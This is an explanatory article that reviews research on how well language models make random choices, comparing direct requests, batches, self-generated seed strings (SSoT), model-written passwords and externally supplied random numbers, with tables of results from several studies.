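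Batches had a more obvious pattern. When asked for 1,024 digits, Gemini 2.5 Pro often wrote the wrong number of them, and it sometimes repeated a sequence such as 3, 7, 1, 8, 2, 6, 5, 4, 9, 0 dozens of times. Each digit appears once in this sequence, so the digit frequencies are equal, but anyone who notices the repetition can predict the next digit.

Zhao and colleagues compared batches with separate requests on a larger scale, asking 11 models for 1,000 values from each of 15 distributions. In batches, the median model passed the statistical test for one distribution, and GPT-4o did best with six. With separate requests, ten models passed none, and Llama 4 Scout passed one, a choice between two results with probabilities of 70% and 30%. On that task, eight of the other models were 0.27 to 0.32 away from the target, about as far as a model would be if it always gave the likelier result.

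Even the modest success of batches may be overstated, because the tests covered only the values and not their order, so a loop like Gemini's would pass. A batch also doesn't help a model that has to make one choice in one conversation. Taking only the first value doesn't solve this, since Gu and colleagues found that the first values were biased too.

### Prompts that come close to even

Some direct requests do give nearly even results. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, wrote 200 questions whose options were meant to be equally good, half of them with a picture. They asked seven models each question 50 times at a temperature of 1 and told them to answer without reasoning. They scored each model by dividing the entropy of its answers by the highest possible entropy, so 1 means an even choice and 0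 means the same answer every time. On English questions without pictures, average scores ranged from 0.11 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.78 for Kimi K2.5.

The prompt's language could change the result completely. Kimi K2.5's average fell from 0.78 in English to 0.18 in Chinese. On a coin flip, GPT 5.1 split 84/16 in English but 54/46 in Chinese. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite split 50/50 in Spanish but gave the same side every time in Chinese. No language was best for all models, so a prompt that works in one language needs testing again after translation.

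With only 50 flips per test, the near-even splits are less certain than the very uneven ones. A fair coin gives a split of 60/40 or more uneven in about one in five such tests.

Most of the models also scored above 0.87 when asked for a four-digit PIN, and Qwen 3.6 Plus reached 0.99. Fifty different answers have at most 5.6 bits of entropy, or 0.42 of the maximum for 10,000 options, so the researchers must have scaled this score differently, and a high score doesn't show that all 10,000 PINs were equally likely. The high scores do suggest that PINs rarely repeated, which is encouraging for self-generated strings. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored below 0.27 and kept producing the same PIN.

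### Preferences for a position or label

A model may favour an option because of its position in the list. When Gu and colleagues asked a model to choose from "left, right, up, down, fire", it favoured "up". When they reordered the list to "up, down, left, right, fire", it favoured "left" and "right". The third option was a favourite both times.

Models also place correct answers unevenly when they write multiple-choice questions. Zhao and colleagues asked six models to write 1,000 medical questions each, one per conversation, and to spread the correct answers evenly over A, B, C and D. GPT-OSS-120B put the correct answer at C in 54.6% of its questions and at A in 4.5%, while GPT-4o put it at B in 46.8% and at D in 5.5%.

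When Zheng and colleagues offered four empty options, most models still chose C most often. Replacing the letters with other symbols didn't make the choices even. On one task with Greek letters, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose γ 86% of the time and Grok 4 Fast chose it 72% of the time. The researchers suggest that γ is popular because it is common in scientific writing. But γ is also the third Greek letter, as C is the third Latin letter, so its position could also explain the result.

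A fixed preference for position may not show up in the totals. Suppose a model always picks the first name on a list, and users put Alice first in half of their requests and Bob first in the other half. Alice and Bob each win 50% of the time, as they would with a fair random choice, but anyone who sees the list can predict the winner from the order of the names.

Researchers can test whether a model's choice is random by asking the question twice with the options swapped. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) applies this check to models that describe their choice between options such as "Male" and "Female" as random. A random choice would give the same option both times in 50% of pairs. The figure would be 0% for a model that always picks whichever option is labelled A, and 100% for one that always picks "Female". Most of the models scored above 50%, so their choices were biased towards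 particular options.

Shuffling the list before each request keeps a model's preference for certain positions from biasing the final result. If the user shuffles Alice and Bob fairly and the model always picks the first name, each has a 50% chance of being picked, but all the randomness comes from the shuffle.

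## Experiments that ask the model to write a string first

A simple test of a self-generated string is to give a model the same choice with and without one and count the answers. Misaki and Akiba ran this test on five models with five target distributions. For each combination, they collected ten batches of 100 answers with the SSoT prompt and ten with a direct request that also told the model to think before answering. They also drew ten batches from a pseudo-random number generator, because even a perfect method misses the target slightly in a batch of 100.

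### Five models and five targets

Two of the targets were coins, one fair and one that should land heads 30% of the time. Two were choices among rock, paper and scissors, one with equal probabilities and one with probabilities of 10%, 20% and 70%. The last was a choice among the words "one" to "nine", with 36% for "nine" and 8% for each of the others.

Misaki and Akiba scored each batch by its Jensen-Shannon divergence from the target. If *P<sub>i</sub>* are the observed frequencies, *Q<sub>i</sub>* the target probabilities and *M<sub>i</sub>* the average of the two, the divergence is

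½ Σ *P<sub>i</sub>* ln(*P<sub>i</sub>*/*M<sub>i</sub>*) + ½ Σ *Q<sub>i</sub>* ln(*Q<sub>i</sub>*/*M<sub>i</sub>*).

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 0.693 when they have no outcome in common. The table gives the average over ten batches, in thousandths, with the value for the direct request before the arrow and the value for SSoT after it.

| Model | Fair coin | 30/70 coin | Even three-way | 10/20/70 | Nine-way |
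|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.0 → 2.9 | 111.5 → 3.5 | 136.0 → 15.3 | 117.3 → 15.7 | 297.3 → 44.9 |
| GPT-4o | 15.6 → 4.4 | 117.3 → 9.6 | 60.6 → 7.1 | 113.1 → 9.8 | 290.3 → 34.2 |
| o4-mini (high) | 3.3 → 0.9 | 86.1 → 13.1 | 67.1 → 10.3 | 115.5 → 17.4 | 61.6 → 18.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 2.4 → 3.4 | 109.5 → 2.5 | 104.6 → 1.8 | 108.7 → 1.3 | 260.6 → 11.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.1 → 3.0 | 69.6 → 1.5 | 106.3 → 5.0 | 49.5 → 4.3 | 138.2 → 18.1 |
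| Generator | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 13.7 |

SSoT brought the answers closer to the target in 24 of the 25 comparisons. On the nine-way choice, DeepSeek-R1's divergence fell from 138 to 18, compared with 14 for the generator. Its total variation distance fell from 0.458 to 0.137, compared with 0.128 for the generator.

The improvement was largest when the options had unequal probabilities. Without a string, GPT-4o scored 117.3 in every batch of the 30/70 coin task. A model gets that score by answering "tails" every time, so GPT-4o answered "tails" in all 1,000 runs. DeepSeek-V3 likewise chose scissors in all 1,000 runs of the 10/20/70 task. With a string, GPT-4o's average distance from the 30/70 target fell from 0.30 to 0.11.

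There was less room for improvement with a fair coin, because three of the models were already close to an even split when asked directly. One of them, QwQ-32B, did slightly worse with a string (3.4, up from 2.4). Misaki and Akiba attribute this to runs in which it used only the string's first character, which was nearly always the same. But the difference could also be chance, because the standard deviation between batches was about 5.

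Only QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 stayed close to the generator on all five targets. Misaki and Akiba attribute this to the two models' long reasoning, which they think produces more complex strings. To test the effect of reasoning length, they had another model, s1.1-32B, write a string and derive a whole number between 0 and 127 from it. Its numbers were more evenly spread when it reasoned for longer, up to 30,000 tokens. But long reasoning isn't enough by itself. The reasoning model o4-mini, set to high effort, had larger errors with SSoT on three of the five targets than GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model.

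Small differences between a model and the generator are weak evidence in this test. QwQ-32B scored better than the generator on three targets, which must be luck if the generator is sound. In batches of 100 flips, a fair coin is on average 0.040 away from even, and a coin that lands heads 55% of the time is on average 0.058 away. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.063 with SSoT, and the generator averaged 0.049. Each of these two averages comes from only ten batches, so DeepSeek-R1's flips could be fair or could favour one side by several percentage points.

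### From two options to 64

Misaki and Akiba then gave DeepSeek-R1 choices among 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 common English words. In one version, all the words had equal probabilities. In the other, one word had a 50% probability and the rest shared the remainder equally, except with two words, where the split was 75/25.

SSoT consistently came closer to the target distribution than several other ways of improving a direct request, and it nearly matched the generator. The other methods included raising the temperature, showing the model up to 50 examples drawn from the target distribution, letting it see its earlier answers, and rotating through 50 paraphrases of the request with the words shuffled each time.

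Paraphrasing and shuffling was the best alternative when all the words had equal probabilities. It did worse on unequal targets, where the model has to act on the stated probabilities. Shuffling cancels a preference for certain positions, but it treats every word alike, so it can't make one word come up half the time.

The results for many options are less precise than those for a few. With 64 equally likely words and 100 runs, a perfect sampler would on average miss about 13 words and have a total variation distance of about 0.33 from the target. That much noise would make a moderate preference for some words hard to detect. The test does rule out the severe biases seen with direct requests, where a few words make up most of the answers.

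### Which derivation rules models choose

Misaki and Akiba had Gemini 2.5 Flash classify the derivation rules DeepSeek-R1 used in 1,200 answers from the tests with 2 to 64 words. They split each rule into three steps: turning the string into a number, scaling that number, and using the result to pick an option.

DeepSeek-R1 mostly used sum-mod when the options had equal probabilities, but used a rolling hash more often when they didn't. It then tended to scale the hash to a fraction between 0 and 1 and compare it with cut-off points. For a 75/25 choice, fractions below 0.75 could give the first word and the rest the second.

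These classifications describe what DeepSeek-R1 wrote about its method. They don't establish that it did the arithmetic correctly, but the paper includes two worked examples that can be checked. In one, DeepSeek-R1 flipped a fair coin with this 32-character string:

7fG2#kL9!pY4@zR6%vD1*sN0&qX5$wT8

The answer depended only on whether the sum of the character codes was even or odd, so the model counted the characters with odd codes instead of adding all 32 codes. It correctly counted 13, which makes the sum odd, and answered "tails".

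For the 30/70 coin, the model used a 31-character string and a rolling hash with a base of 256. It started from zero and, for each character, multiplied the running number by 256, added the character's code and kept the remainder after dividing by 100. The first three characters, 8, s and D, have codes 56, 115 and 68, which gave running numbers of 56, 51 and 24. After all 31 characters, the result was 29, below the cut-off of 30, so the answer was "heads". This calculation is also correct.

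The base of 256 is not ideal, because 256 and 100 are both divisible by 4. Every character except the last therefore adds a multiple of 4 to the total, so only the last character affects the remainder after division by 4. If every string ended in 1, only 25 of the 100 possible results could occur. Eight of those are below 30, so even if all the other characters were random, the chance of heads would be 32% instead of 30%, which is a small error.

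In open-ended writing, DeepSeek-R1 used its string differently. Asked for a fable about a lemur and a light bulb, it split a 25-character string into five blocks and added up the character codes in each. The remainders of these sums determined the setting, the lemur's character, the state of the bulb, the conflict and the moral. A remainder of 0 put the story in an urban alley, but the answer doesn't list the settings for 1 and 2. Misaki and Akiba note that the lists of possibilities in the model's reasoning differed from those behind its final answer. This matters little for a fable, which has no target distribution, but a lottery would need its list of outcomes fixed in advance.

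### How long the string should be

In theory, longer strings work better, but the model has to do more arithmetic on them. Misaki and Akiba tested this trade-off by telling DeepSeek-R1 how many characters to write for the nine-way choice. The model wrote close to the requested number up to 40 characters, and somewhat more than requested beyond that. The table shows how far its answers were from the target. For comparison, the distance was 0.458 with a direct request and 0.128 for the generator.

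| Characters requested | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 40 | 48 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.446 | 0.222 | 0.141 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.179 | 0.244 | 0.264 |

Eight-character strings were barely better than no string. Arithmetic errors are an unlikely cause, since eight character codes are easier to add than 24. Eight characters would also be enough for sum-mod if they were drawn independently and evenly, so the short strings were probably too repetitive or too regular. Sakana AI's demonstration string, xK9mQ3p2, also has eight characters, which makes the method easy to follow but is too short for a choice like this one.

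The error was lowest at 24 characters and then mostly rose. Misaki and Akiba attribute the rise to arithmetic mistakes, which become more likely with every added character. This is plausible, particularly for a rolling hash, where one wrong step usually changes the final result. But they don't report how many mistakes the model made.

Another result suggests that length isn't the only problem. When the prompt left the length open, DeepSeek-R1's strings averaged about 45 characters across the five original tasks, and its distance on the nine-way choice was 0.137. This matched the best fixed length and was better than the 0.191 and 0.179 for prompts that required 40 and 48 characters. Having to meet an exact length may have changed how the model wrote the string or which rule it chose. For a model like DeepSeek-R1, leaving the length open seems to work about as well as asking for 24 characters.

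### Smaller models

The five original models are all fairly capable. When Misaki and Akiba repeated the test on six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the results were much less consistent. The table uses the same units as before, and the result for the direct request comes before the arrow.

| Model | 30/70 coin | Even three-way | Nine-way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.6 → 24.2 | 66.5 → 7.7 | 293.7 → 60.2 |
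| Qwen3-4B | 117.3 → 42.4 | 31.2 → 55.8 | 300.2 → 104.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 94.5 → 10.9 | 305.6 → 259.4 | 300.2 → 229.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 75.1 → 9.9 | 123.1 → 4.7 | 244.5 → 75.2 |
| Qwen3-thinking-4B | 117.3 → 2.1 | 189.8 → 5.0 | 258.6 → 31.1 |
| Nemotron-Qwen-1.5B | 62.0 → 51.5 | 258.9 → 75.5 | 221.1 → 118.4 |

SSoT can make a small model worse at random choices. Qwen3-1.7B's score on a fair coin rose from 21 to 107, which corresponds to a shift from roughly a 70/30 split to roughly 91/9. Qwen3-4B also did worse on the fair coin and on the even three-way choice.

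Qwen3-1.7B improved on the 30/70 coin, but that doesn't prove that its calculation worked. A coin that lands tails 82% of the time would score about 10 on that target, close to the model's 10.9, so a model that heavily favours tails regardless of the prompt can look fairly accurate when the target also favours tails.

Training for reasoning seems to matter as much as size. The last three models in the table had extra reasoning training, and SSoT helped them more consistently. With a string, Qwen3-thinking-4B came closer to the target than Qwen3-8B on four of the five tasks, despite having half as many parameters. Misaki and Akiba's rough threshold of 8 billion parameters is therefore only a guide, and anyone using a small model would need to test that model on the actual choice.

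marimo's *Seed of Thought* is a notebook for running such a test on a personal computer. It asks a small Qwen2.5 model for a digit, a letter or a coin flip between 100 and 5,000 times, with and without a string, and compares the frequencies. It also flips the coin with the two options in either order, which can reveal a preference for a position. The strings have only 12 characters and the largest of the models has 3 billion parameters, so this is a hard setting for the method. A poor result there wouldn't contradict the results for larger models.

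### A shorter prompt

The full SSoT prompt is several paragraphs long, but most of it may be unnecessary. Misaki and Akiba tried a two-sentence version with instructions to write a complex random string, manipulate it to guide any random decisions, and then answer. On DeepSeek-R1, this version had a lower error than the full prompt on four of the five targets. On the nine-way choice, its score was 25, compared with 18 for the full prompt. All these differences are small compared with the variation between batches.

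They consider it essential to tell the model to write out the manipulation. Without that instruction, they warn, a reasoning model may make up a derivation without using the string.

Writing out the string and the reasoning makes the response fairly long, even for a simple choice. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), which compares its own training method with SSoT, allows up to 2,048 tokens for the string, the reasoning and the answer. The equivalent direct request asks for only a single number.

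### Numbers from a continuous range

SSoT helped less when the answer could be any number in a range. Misaki and Akiba asked DeepSeek-R1 for numbers from three continuous distributions: an even spread between 0 and 1, a bell curve, and Beta(2, 5), a lopsided curve that puts most numbers below 0.5.

They measured the error with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap, at any cut-off, between the share of answers below the cut-off and the share that should be there. With 100 answers, a perfect sampler would average about 0.09, and a value above roughly 0.13 would count as evidence of a real difference.

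| Distribution | Direct request | SSoT |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread, 0 to 1 | 0.220 | 0.187 |
| Bell curve | 0.129 | 0.108 |
| Beta(2, 5) | 0.177 | 0.113 |

The largest improvement was on Beta(2, 5), where the average fell below 0.13. The even spread remained clearly wrong, which is surprising because it should be the easiest of the three. A model could divide a remainder between 0 and 9,999 by 10,000, whereas the two curves need a further conversion. Misaki and Akiba don't analyse the rules DeepSeek-R1 used here, so it isn't clear whether the strings or the calculations caused the error. Users who need a number from a range may do better by dividing the range into a fixed set of options.

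### When a model makes up its own seed

Gu and colleagues report a result that seems to contradict these findings. They gave models the code for a small pseudo-random number generator and had them work through it by hand, without running it. Capable models produced nearly even choices when the prompt provided a different seed each time. But when the models had to make up the seed themselves, they favoured certain seeds, and their choices were biased again.

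The generator can't correct this bias. It multiplies the seed by 1,103,515,245, adds 12,345 and takes the remainder after division by 2<sup>31</sup>. To choose a digit from 0 to 9, it uses the last digit of that remainder. A seed of 42 gives 1,250,496,027, so every run that starts from 42 chooses 7.

Repeated strings limit SSoT in the same way. The main difference is that SSoT has the model write a longer string. A seed such as 42 or 1234 has only a few characters, and models choose some short numbers far more often than others. A 45-character string takes many more sampler draws, and no single string is likely to appear as often as 42. Misaki and Akiba's length test fits this explanation. With eight characters, DeepSeek-R1 was almost as far from the target as with no string, and with 24 it was close to the generator. The results of both papers therefore indicate that a short seed written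 by the model is a poor source of randomness.

The two papers also used mostly different models. Gu and colleagues worked mainly with Gemini and Qwen3, and don't say how many runs they used for the self-chosen seeds or how often each seed came up. Qwen3-8B appears in both papers, though not in the same test. Its direct choices were heavily biased in both. SSoT greatly improved its nine-way score, from 294 to 60, but that is still more than four times the generator's, so the self-generated string did not make it an accurate sampler.

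The papers also set different standards for success. Gu and colleagues usually collected 1,024 answers and tested whether chance could explain the gap from the target, while Misaki and Akiba measured the size of the gap in batches of 100. SSoT cut the gap for GPT-4o's 30/70 coin by almost two thirds, which would count as a success by Misaki and Akiba's standard. It would fail Gu and colleagues' test, because a remaining bias of about 0.1 would give a p-value below 10<sup>−10</sup> over 1,024 flips. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) notes that writing a string first can bring frequencies much closer to the target, but that earlier tests mostly used moderate probabilities and relatively few runs.

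Misaki and Akiba's data would allow a stricter test. They collected 1,000 answers for each combination of model and target, but split them into ten batches and averaged the batches' errors. If they combined the batches, a fair coin's share of heads would be within 0.031 of one half 95% of the time, compared with 0.098 for a single batch. Combining the batches would therefore detect most coins with a 55/45 bias, which averaging the errors of small batches can easily miss.

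## How random the strings themselves are

A derivation rule cannot add randomness the string lacks, so the method depends on how much a model's strings vary between runs. The most striking evidence of repetition comes from passwords.

### Fifty requests for a password

The security company Irregular sent the prompt "Please generate a password" to several models, 50 times each, always in a new conversation (*Vibe Password Generation*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 produced only 30 different passwords, and one of them, G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w, came up 18 times. Six characters, including L, 9 and m, appeared in every password, and most letters of the alphabet never appeared. No password used the same character twice, although only about 16% of truly random 16-character passwords drawn from a set of 70 characters would have no repeats.

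GPT-5.2 usually offered several passwords at once, so Irregular compared the first one from each response. Of these 50 passwords, 44 began with a lower-case v, and 20 began with vQ7!mZ2. Even so, 49 of the 50 were different. Gemini 3 Flash began 41 of its passwords with K or k but never repeated a whole password.

### Two estimates of the entropy

Irregular estimated the entropy of Claude's passwords from character frequencies. With 70 possible characters, a random character has log<sub>2</sub> 70, or 6.13 bits, so a random 16-character password has about 98 bits. Claude's first character was G in 52% of the passwords and k in 18%, and the entropy for that position was 2.08 bits. The estimates for all 16 positions add up to about 27 bits.

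Adding up the entropy at each position overstates the total when the characters depend on one another. Suppose a model writes only two passwords, equally often, and they differ in all 16 positions. Each position has one bit of entropy, so this method gives 16 bits, but the true entropy is one bit. Claude's characters also depend on one another, because each time it repeats its most common password, all the characters repeat together.

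For GPT-5.2, Irregular used the model's own probabilities to calculate the entropy of one 20-character password. OpenAI's service can report the five most likely tokens at each step, and each token in this password was a single character. The researchers treated all the remaining characters as a sixth option. The first character had 2.19 bits of entropy, and most of the others had less than one. The fifteenth was a 2, which had a probability of 99.7%. The total was about 20 bits, compared with more than 120 for a truly random password of that length.

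This second method allows for dependence between characters, because each probability takes the earlier characters into account. But it used only one password, and another could give a different total. Both estimates are also averages, which can hide a very common string. An attacker who tried Claude's most common password first would succeed 36% of the time, even though the 27-bit estimate suggests that guessing would take millions of attempts.

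Ordinary strength meters don't detect this weakness. The password manager KeePass rated one of Claude's passwords at around 100 bits, and a meter called zxcvbn estimated that cracking it would take centuries. These tools score a single password by its characters. According to *That Was Then, This Is Now* (2019), a study of password managers, zxcvbn looks for dictionary words and simple patterns. Claude's most frequent password has neither, and its weakness is visible only when someone compares passwords from separate runs.

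Model-written passwords have also reached real software. Irregular searched the code-sharing site GitHub for K7#mP9, a common opening in passwords from two earlier Claude models, and k9#vL, a fragment typical of Gemini 3. The searches returned dozens of results, including test code and setup instructions. Coding agents can run a proper password generator, but they sometimes make up a password instead. Claude Opus 4.6 did this when the only change to the request was from "generate a password" to "suggest a password".

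### What temperature changes

Irregular ran the main tests at a temperature of 0.7, and Claude's most common password made up 36% of the results. At zero, Claude gave that password in all ten runs. At 1.0, the highest setting Claude allows, the password came up twice in ten runs. Ten runs are too few to tell whether its share really fell.

A larger study found that higher temperatures weaken the patterns in a model's random sequences without removing them. Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026), in *FLIPS*, had 25 models write random sequences of two symbols, such as 0 and 1 or "car" and "sun". They varied the temperature and other settings to create 237 configurations, then trained a classifier to identify which configuration had written a set of sequences. Given 32 sequences, the classifier was right 77% of the time, compared with less than 0.5% for a random guess. Its accuracy was 98%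 for models at a temperature of 0.4 and 72% at 1.0.

Richardeau and colleagues also examined the probability of each symbol at each step. For most pairs of symbols, the two probabilities were within a factor of two of each other in less than a quarter of the steps. The researchers conclude that the sampler rarely determines the choice. The result doesn't establish that, because a 70/30 step falls outside the factor-of-two threshold and still supplies 0.88 bits of entropy. Many such steps could supply plenty of randomness, even though the sequences have a recognisable style.

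### Strings requested as random

*Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* asked six models for random strings and collected 1,000 from each. Asking for passwords instead might have encouraged a conventional mix of letters, digits and symbols. Each string had 16 characters, drawn from the 95 printable ASCII characters. None of the models used these characters evenly. Kimi-K2.5 used only 29 of them, and MiniMax-M2.5 used all 95 but used some much more often than others.

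Uneven characters are a fairly mild problem, because sum-mod can cancel their biases. Repeated openings are more worrying, because they could mean that whole strings repeat. In a second experiment in the same paper, models wrote two random strings per run. For Claude Opus 4.6, 53% of the four-character openings and 26% of the eight-character openings were repeats, compared with 8% and 0.4% for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. There are about 81 million possible four-character openings, so truly random strings would almost never share one. Even with the SSoT prompt, Qwen3.5-27B repeatedly began its strings with K7mP9xQ2.

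The harm from a repeated opening depends on the derivation rule. In that second experiment, the rule compared the two strings character by character to produce 16 binary digits, then read them as a number between 0 and 1. The first digit decides which half of the range the number falls in, so a predictable opening is especially harmful. The researchers recomputed the results with a program to exclude the models' arithmetic errors, and measured the largest gap between the actual and target distributions. For Claude, the gap was 0.342 with the original strings and 0.137 after the model shuffled each string's characters. Strings from a conventional random generator gave a gap of 0.055. Shuffling would make no difference to sum-mod, because the order of the characters doesn't affect a sum.

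The 5,000 strings that Misaki and Akiba collected from DeepSeek-R1 look more random. Their character frequencies declined gradually from the most common to the rarest, with no small group dominating. Characters two or three places apart were nearly independent. For division by 9, the total variation distance from independence was 0.051 at two places and 0.041 at three.

These statistics don't include a count of repeated strings, but DeepSeek-R1's three-way choices are indirect evidence that no single string made up as much as 36% of its runs. The choices were close to even, and sum-mod would have made them very uneven if one string had been that common.

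### When only the first character counts

Misaki and Akiba examined 1,000 fair coin flips by QwQ-32B and found that the model began 947 of its strings with the digit 7. In most runs this did no harm, because the rule used more of the string. But the rule was a bad match for the strings in 50 runs, where the model chose heads or tails from the character code of the first character alone. The string began with 7 in 45 of those runs, and the model answered "tails" in 43 of them. The code for 7 is 55, and an odd number usually meant tails.

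The researchers report that the split was nearly ideal when these 50 runs were excluded. If the other 950 flips were fair, the 50 bad runs would raise the overall share of tails to only about 52%. This shift is too small to explain most of QwQ-32B's slightly worse coin-flip score with SSoT.

In about one run in 20, QwQ-32B did not follow the prompt's instruction to use the whole string. Misaki and Akiba suggest steering models towards more robust rules, such as a rolling hash. Naming the exact rule in the prompt would be a simple way to do this.

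### Longer reasoning and harder-to-compress strings

Misaki and Akiba used budget forcing to control how long s1.1-32B reasoned. This method cuts a model's reasoning short or makes it continue until it reaches a set length. Longer reasoning made the numbers the model derived from its strings more evenly distributed.

Better strings or better arithmetic could explain this. The sampler may also contribute, because longer reasoning involves more random draws before the string begins, which gives two runs more chances to diverge.

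Their experiment at temperature zero tested the strings alone. The researchers joined the 100 strings that the model wrote in sequence and analysed the first 3,000 characters. They used zlib, a compression program that replaces repeated stretches with short references, and Lempel-Ziv complexity, which counts the new patterns that appear as one reads through a text. By both measures, longer reasoning produced more complex text.

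Compression measures repetition within a text, but a random choice needs variation between runs. Claude's most common password has no repeated characters, so a compression program finds nothing to shorten, yet all ten runs at temperature zero produced it. Ten copies joined together would compress to little more than the size of one.

Gu and colleagues note that a model imitating a random number generator in text must keep track of the generator's state between calls. In the experiment at temperature zero, the growing list of earlier strings in the prompt provided that record, but a model making a single choice in a new conversation has no such list.

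*The measures of pseudorandomness and the NIST tests* (2018) cites a warning from NIST, the US standards agency, that no set of statistical tests can certify a generator for a particular use. It adds that test results apply only to the outputs tested. To detect repetition between runs, researchers would therefore need to collect strings from separate conversations and either compress them together or count the duplicates.

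### From passwords to coin flips

Twenty bits of entropy is far too little for a password, because an attacker could try all of the roughly one million possibilities. A fair coin flip needs only one bit, so strings that make terrible passwords may still be random enough for a simple choice.

Irregular's printed password lists can be used to test this. In the table, each password serves as a self-generated string that decides a coin flip, with an even number for heads and an odd number for tails. In one column, the number comes from applying sum-mod to all the characters, and in the last column it comes from the first character's code alone.

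| Model | Different strings out of 50 | Runs with the most common string | Heads–tails, all characters | Heads–tails, first character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 | 18 | 16–34 | 6–44 |
| GPT-5.2 | 49 | 2 | 26–24 | 45–5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 1 | 25–25 | 4–46 |

The passwords from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash follow obvious patterns, but sum-mod still turns them into nearly even splits. Fifty flips could miss a moderate bias but would probably reveal a severe one. Using only the first character produces a heavily biased coin for all three models.

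Claude's coin flips are uneven even when they use all the characters in the string. A fair coin would give a split this uneven less than 2% of the time. The whole imbalance comes from Claude's most common password, which always gives tails. The other 32 runs split 16–16. So a few very common strings bias a coin flip more than an obvious pattern in strings that rarely repeat does.

Claude's 36% figure may not apply to SSoT. The SSoT prompt asks for a "unique and complex" string and doesn't suggest the usual format of a password, and reasoning models usually respond with a longer string. But the repeated openings in Claude's random strings are reason enough to check. Users can send the actual prompt in 50 or more new conversations and count how often a whole string repeats. Fifty runs usually wouldn't show a repeat of a string that comes up 1% of the time, but such a string would shift a coin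 flip by only half a percentage point if the other strings split evenly.

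## Experiments that supply randomness from outside

When a model bases its choices on strings it generates itself, the choices can deviate from the target distribution because the strings vary too little between runs or because the model miscalculates. Researchers can separate the two causes by giving the model a string or number from a conventional random generator. If its choices then follow the target distribution, its own strings were the problem. Otherwise, the problem is how it uses the string or number.

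### Turning a supplied number into a choice

Gu and colleagues included a random number between 0 and 1 in their prompts. In one example, Qwen3-32B received 0.6394 and had to choose evenly among seven colours. It divided the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal parts, found that the number fell in the fifth, and answered "purple", the fifth colour on the list.

The same method works for unequal probabilities if the parts have different widths. When the target was left 20%, right 40%, up 30% and down 10%, "right" covered the range from 0.2 to 0.6, so a supplied 0.3366 gave "right". For a bell curve, the model has to find the value that has the supplied fraction of the curve below it. Qwen3-32B received 0.0250 for a curve with an average of −23 and a standard deviation of 1. About 2.5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.96 standard deviations below the average, so the model answered −24.96.

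Gemini 3.0 Pro used one supplied number to make two random choices. It had to sample from a mixture of two bell curves, with a 40% chance of using the first and a 60% chance of using the second. The supplied number, 0.6394, fell between 0.4 and 1, the range assigned to the second curve, so the model chose that curve. It then calculated how far along that range the number lay, (0.6394 − 0.4)/0.6 = 0.399, and used the result to pick a value from the curve. This is sound because the number's position within a range is still evenly distributed once the range is known.

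Small models could not do these conversions reliably. The table gives p-values for Qwen3 models of different sizes. A value below 0.05 is evidence that the answers missed the target.

| Parameters (billions) | 0.6 | 1.7 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even choice, 0 to 9 | 0.00 | 0.0002 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Bell curve | below 10<sup>−231</sup> | below 10<sup>−185</sup> | 10<sup>−46</sup> | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.78 |

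The four identical values of 0.23 probably mean that these models received the same numbers and converted nearly all of them correctly, so they gave the same digits. When Qwen3-8B was asked directly for a digit, its p-value was below 10<sup>−300</sup>. Its arithmetic was good enough for an even choice, but it lacked a random number.

### Working through a generator by hand

When Gu and colleagues had models work through a generator's code by hand from a supplied seed, they also compared each model's digit with the one the program would produce. Qwen3-1.7B matched the program 21.3% of the time, Qwen3-4B 92.6%, Qwen3-8B 97.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94.3%. The three more accurate models made too few errors to change the digit frequencies much. Even if all of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers were the same digit, they would add at most 0.025 to the total variation distance.

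The choice of seeds matters more. The researchers suggest using each run's position in the series plus a constant, which gives seeds such as 1000, 1001 and 1002. With this generator, even seeds always produce odd digits and odd seeds always produce even ones, so the digits alternate and each one rules out half the possibilities for the next. The digit frequencies don't reveal this pattern. Qwen3-8B's p-value was 1.00, which means that a truly random sampler would almost always produce less uniform counts. Unpredictable seeds would solve the problem, but they would have to come from another generator.

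The bell curve was much harder because the program needs two random numbers for each value. To get the first, it multiplies a large constant by a small seed. To get the second, it multiplies the same constant by the first result, which can have ten digits. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to multiply 1,103,515,245 by 444,797,859, and its answer was wrong from the fifth digit onwards. Its accuracy on the bell curve was below 5%.

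Simulating a generator therefore offers little practical benefit. Someone has to supply a fresh seed for every run anyway, and could just as easily supply a random number for the model to convert.

### Code that repeated its seed

A model that can run code doesn't need to do the arithmetic itself. Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write Python programs and run them in a sandbox, an isolated environment. The programs called Python's standard random functions without setting a seed, which is normally correct because Python chooses a new seed each time it starts. But the digits were still heavily biased across separate runs. The researchers suspect that the sandbox was setting the same seed every time.

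When told to set a different seed on each run, for example from the current time, Gemini 3.0 Pro did so reliably, and its choices matched the target. The Gemini 2.5 models sometimes left out the line that sets the seed, and their choices remained biased to varying degrees. Using the clock is also imperfect, because runs that start at almost the same moment can get the same seed.

As with the repeated passwords, nobody could have noticed this failure from a single run. The program was sensible and called a proper random function, and the model reported the result.

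### A supplied string or the model's own

Misaki and Akiba tested outside strings on DeepSeek-R1, using the choices among 2 to 64 words. When each prompt contained a new random string, the choices came closer to the target distribution than with a direct request. But when the words had unequal probabilities, SSoT did better than the outside string.

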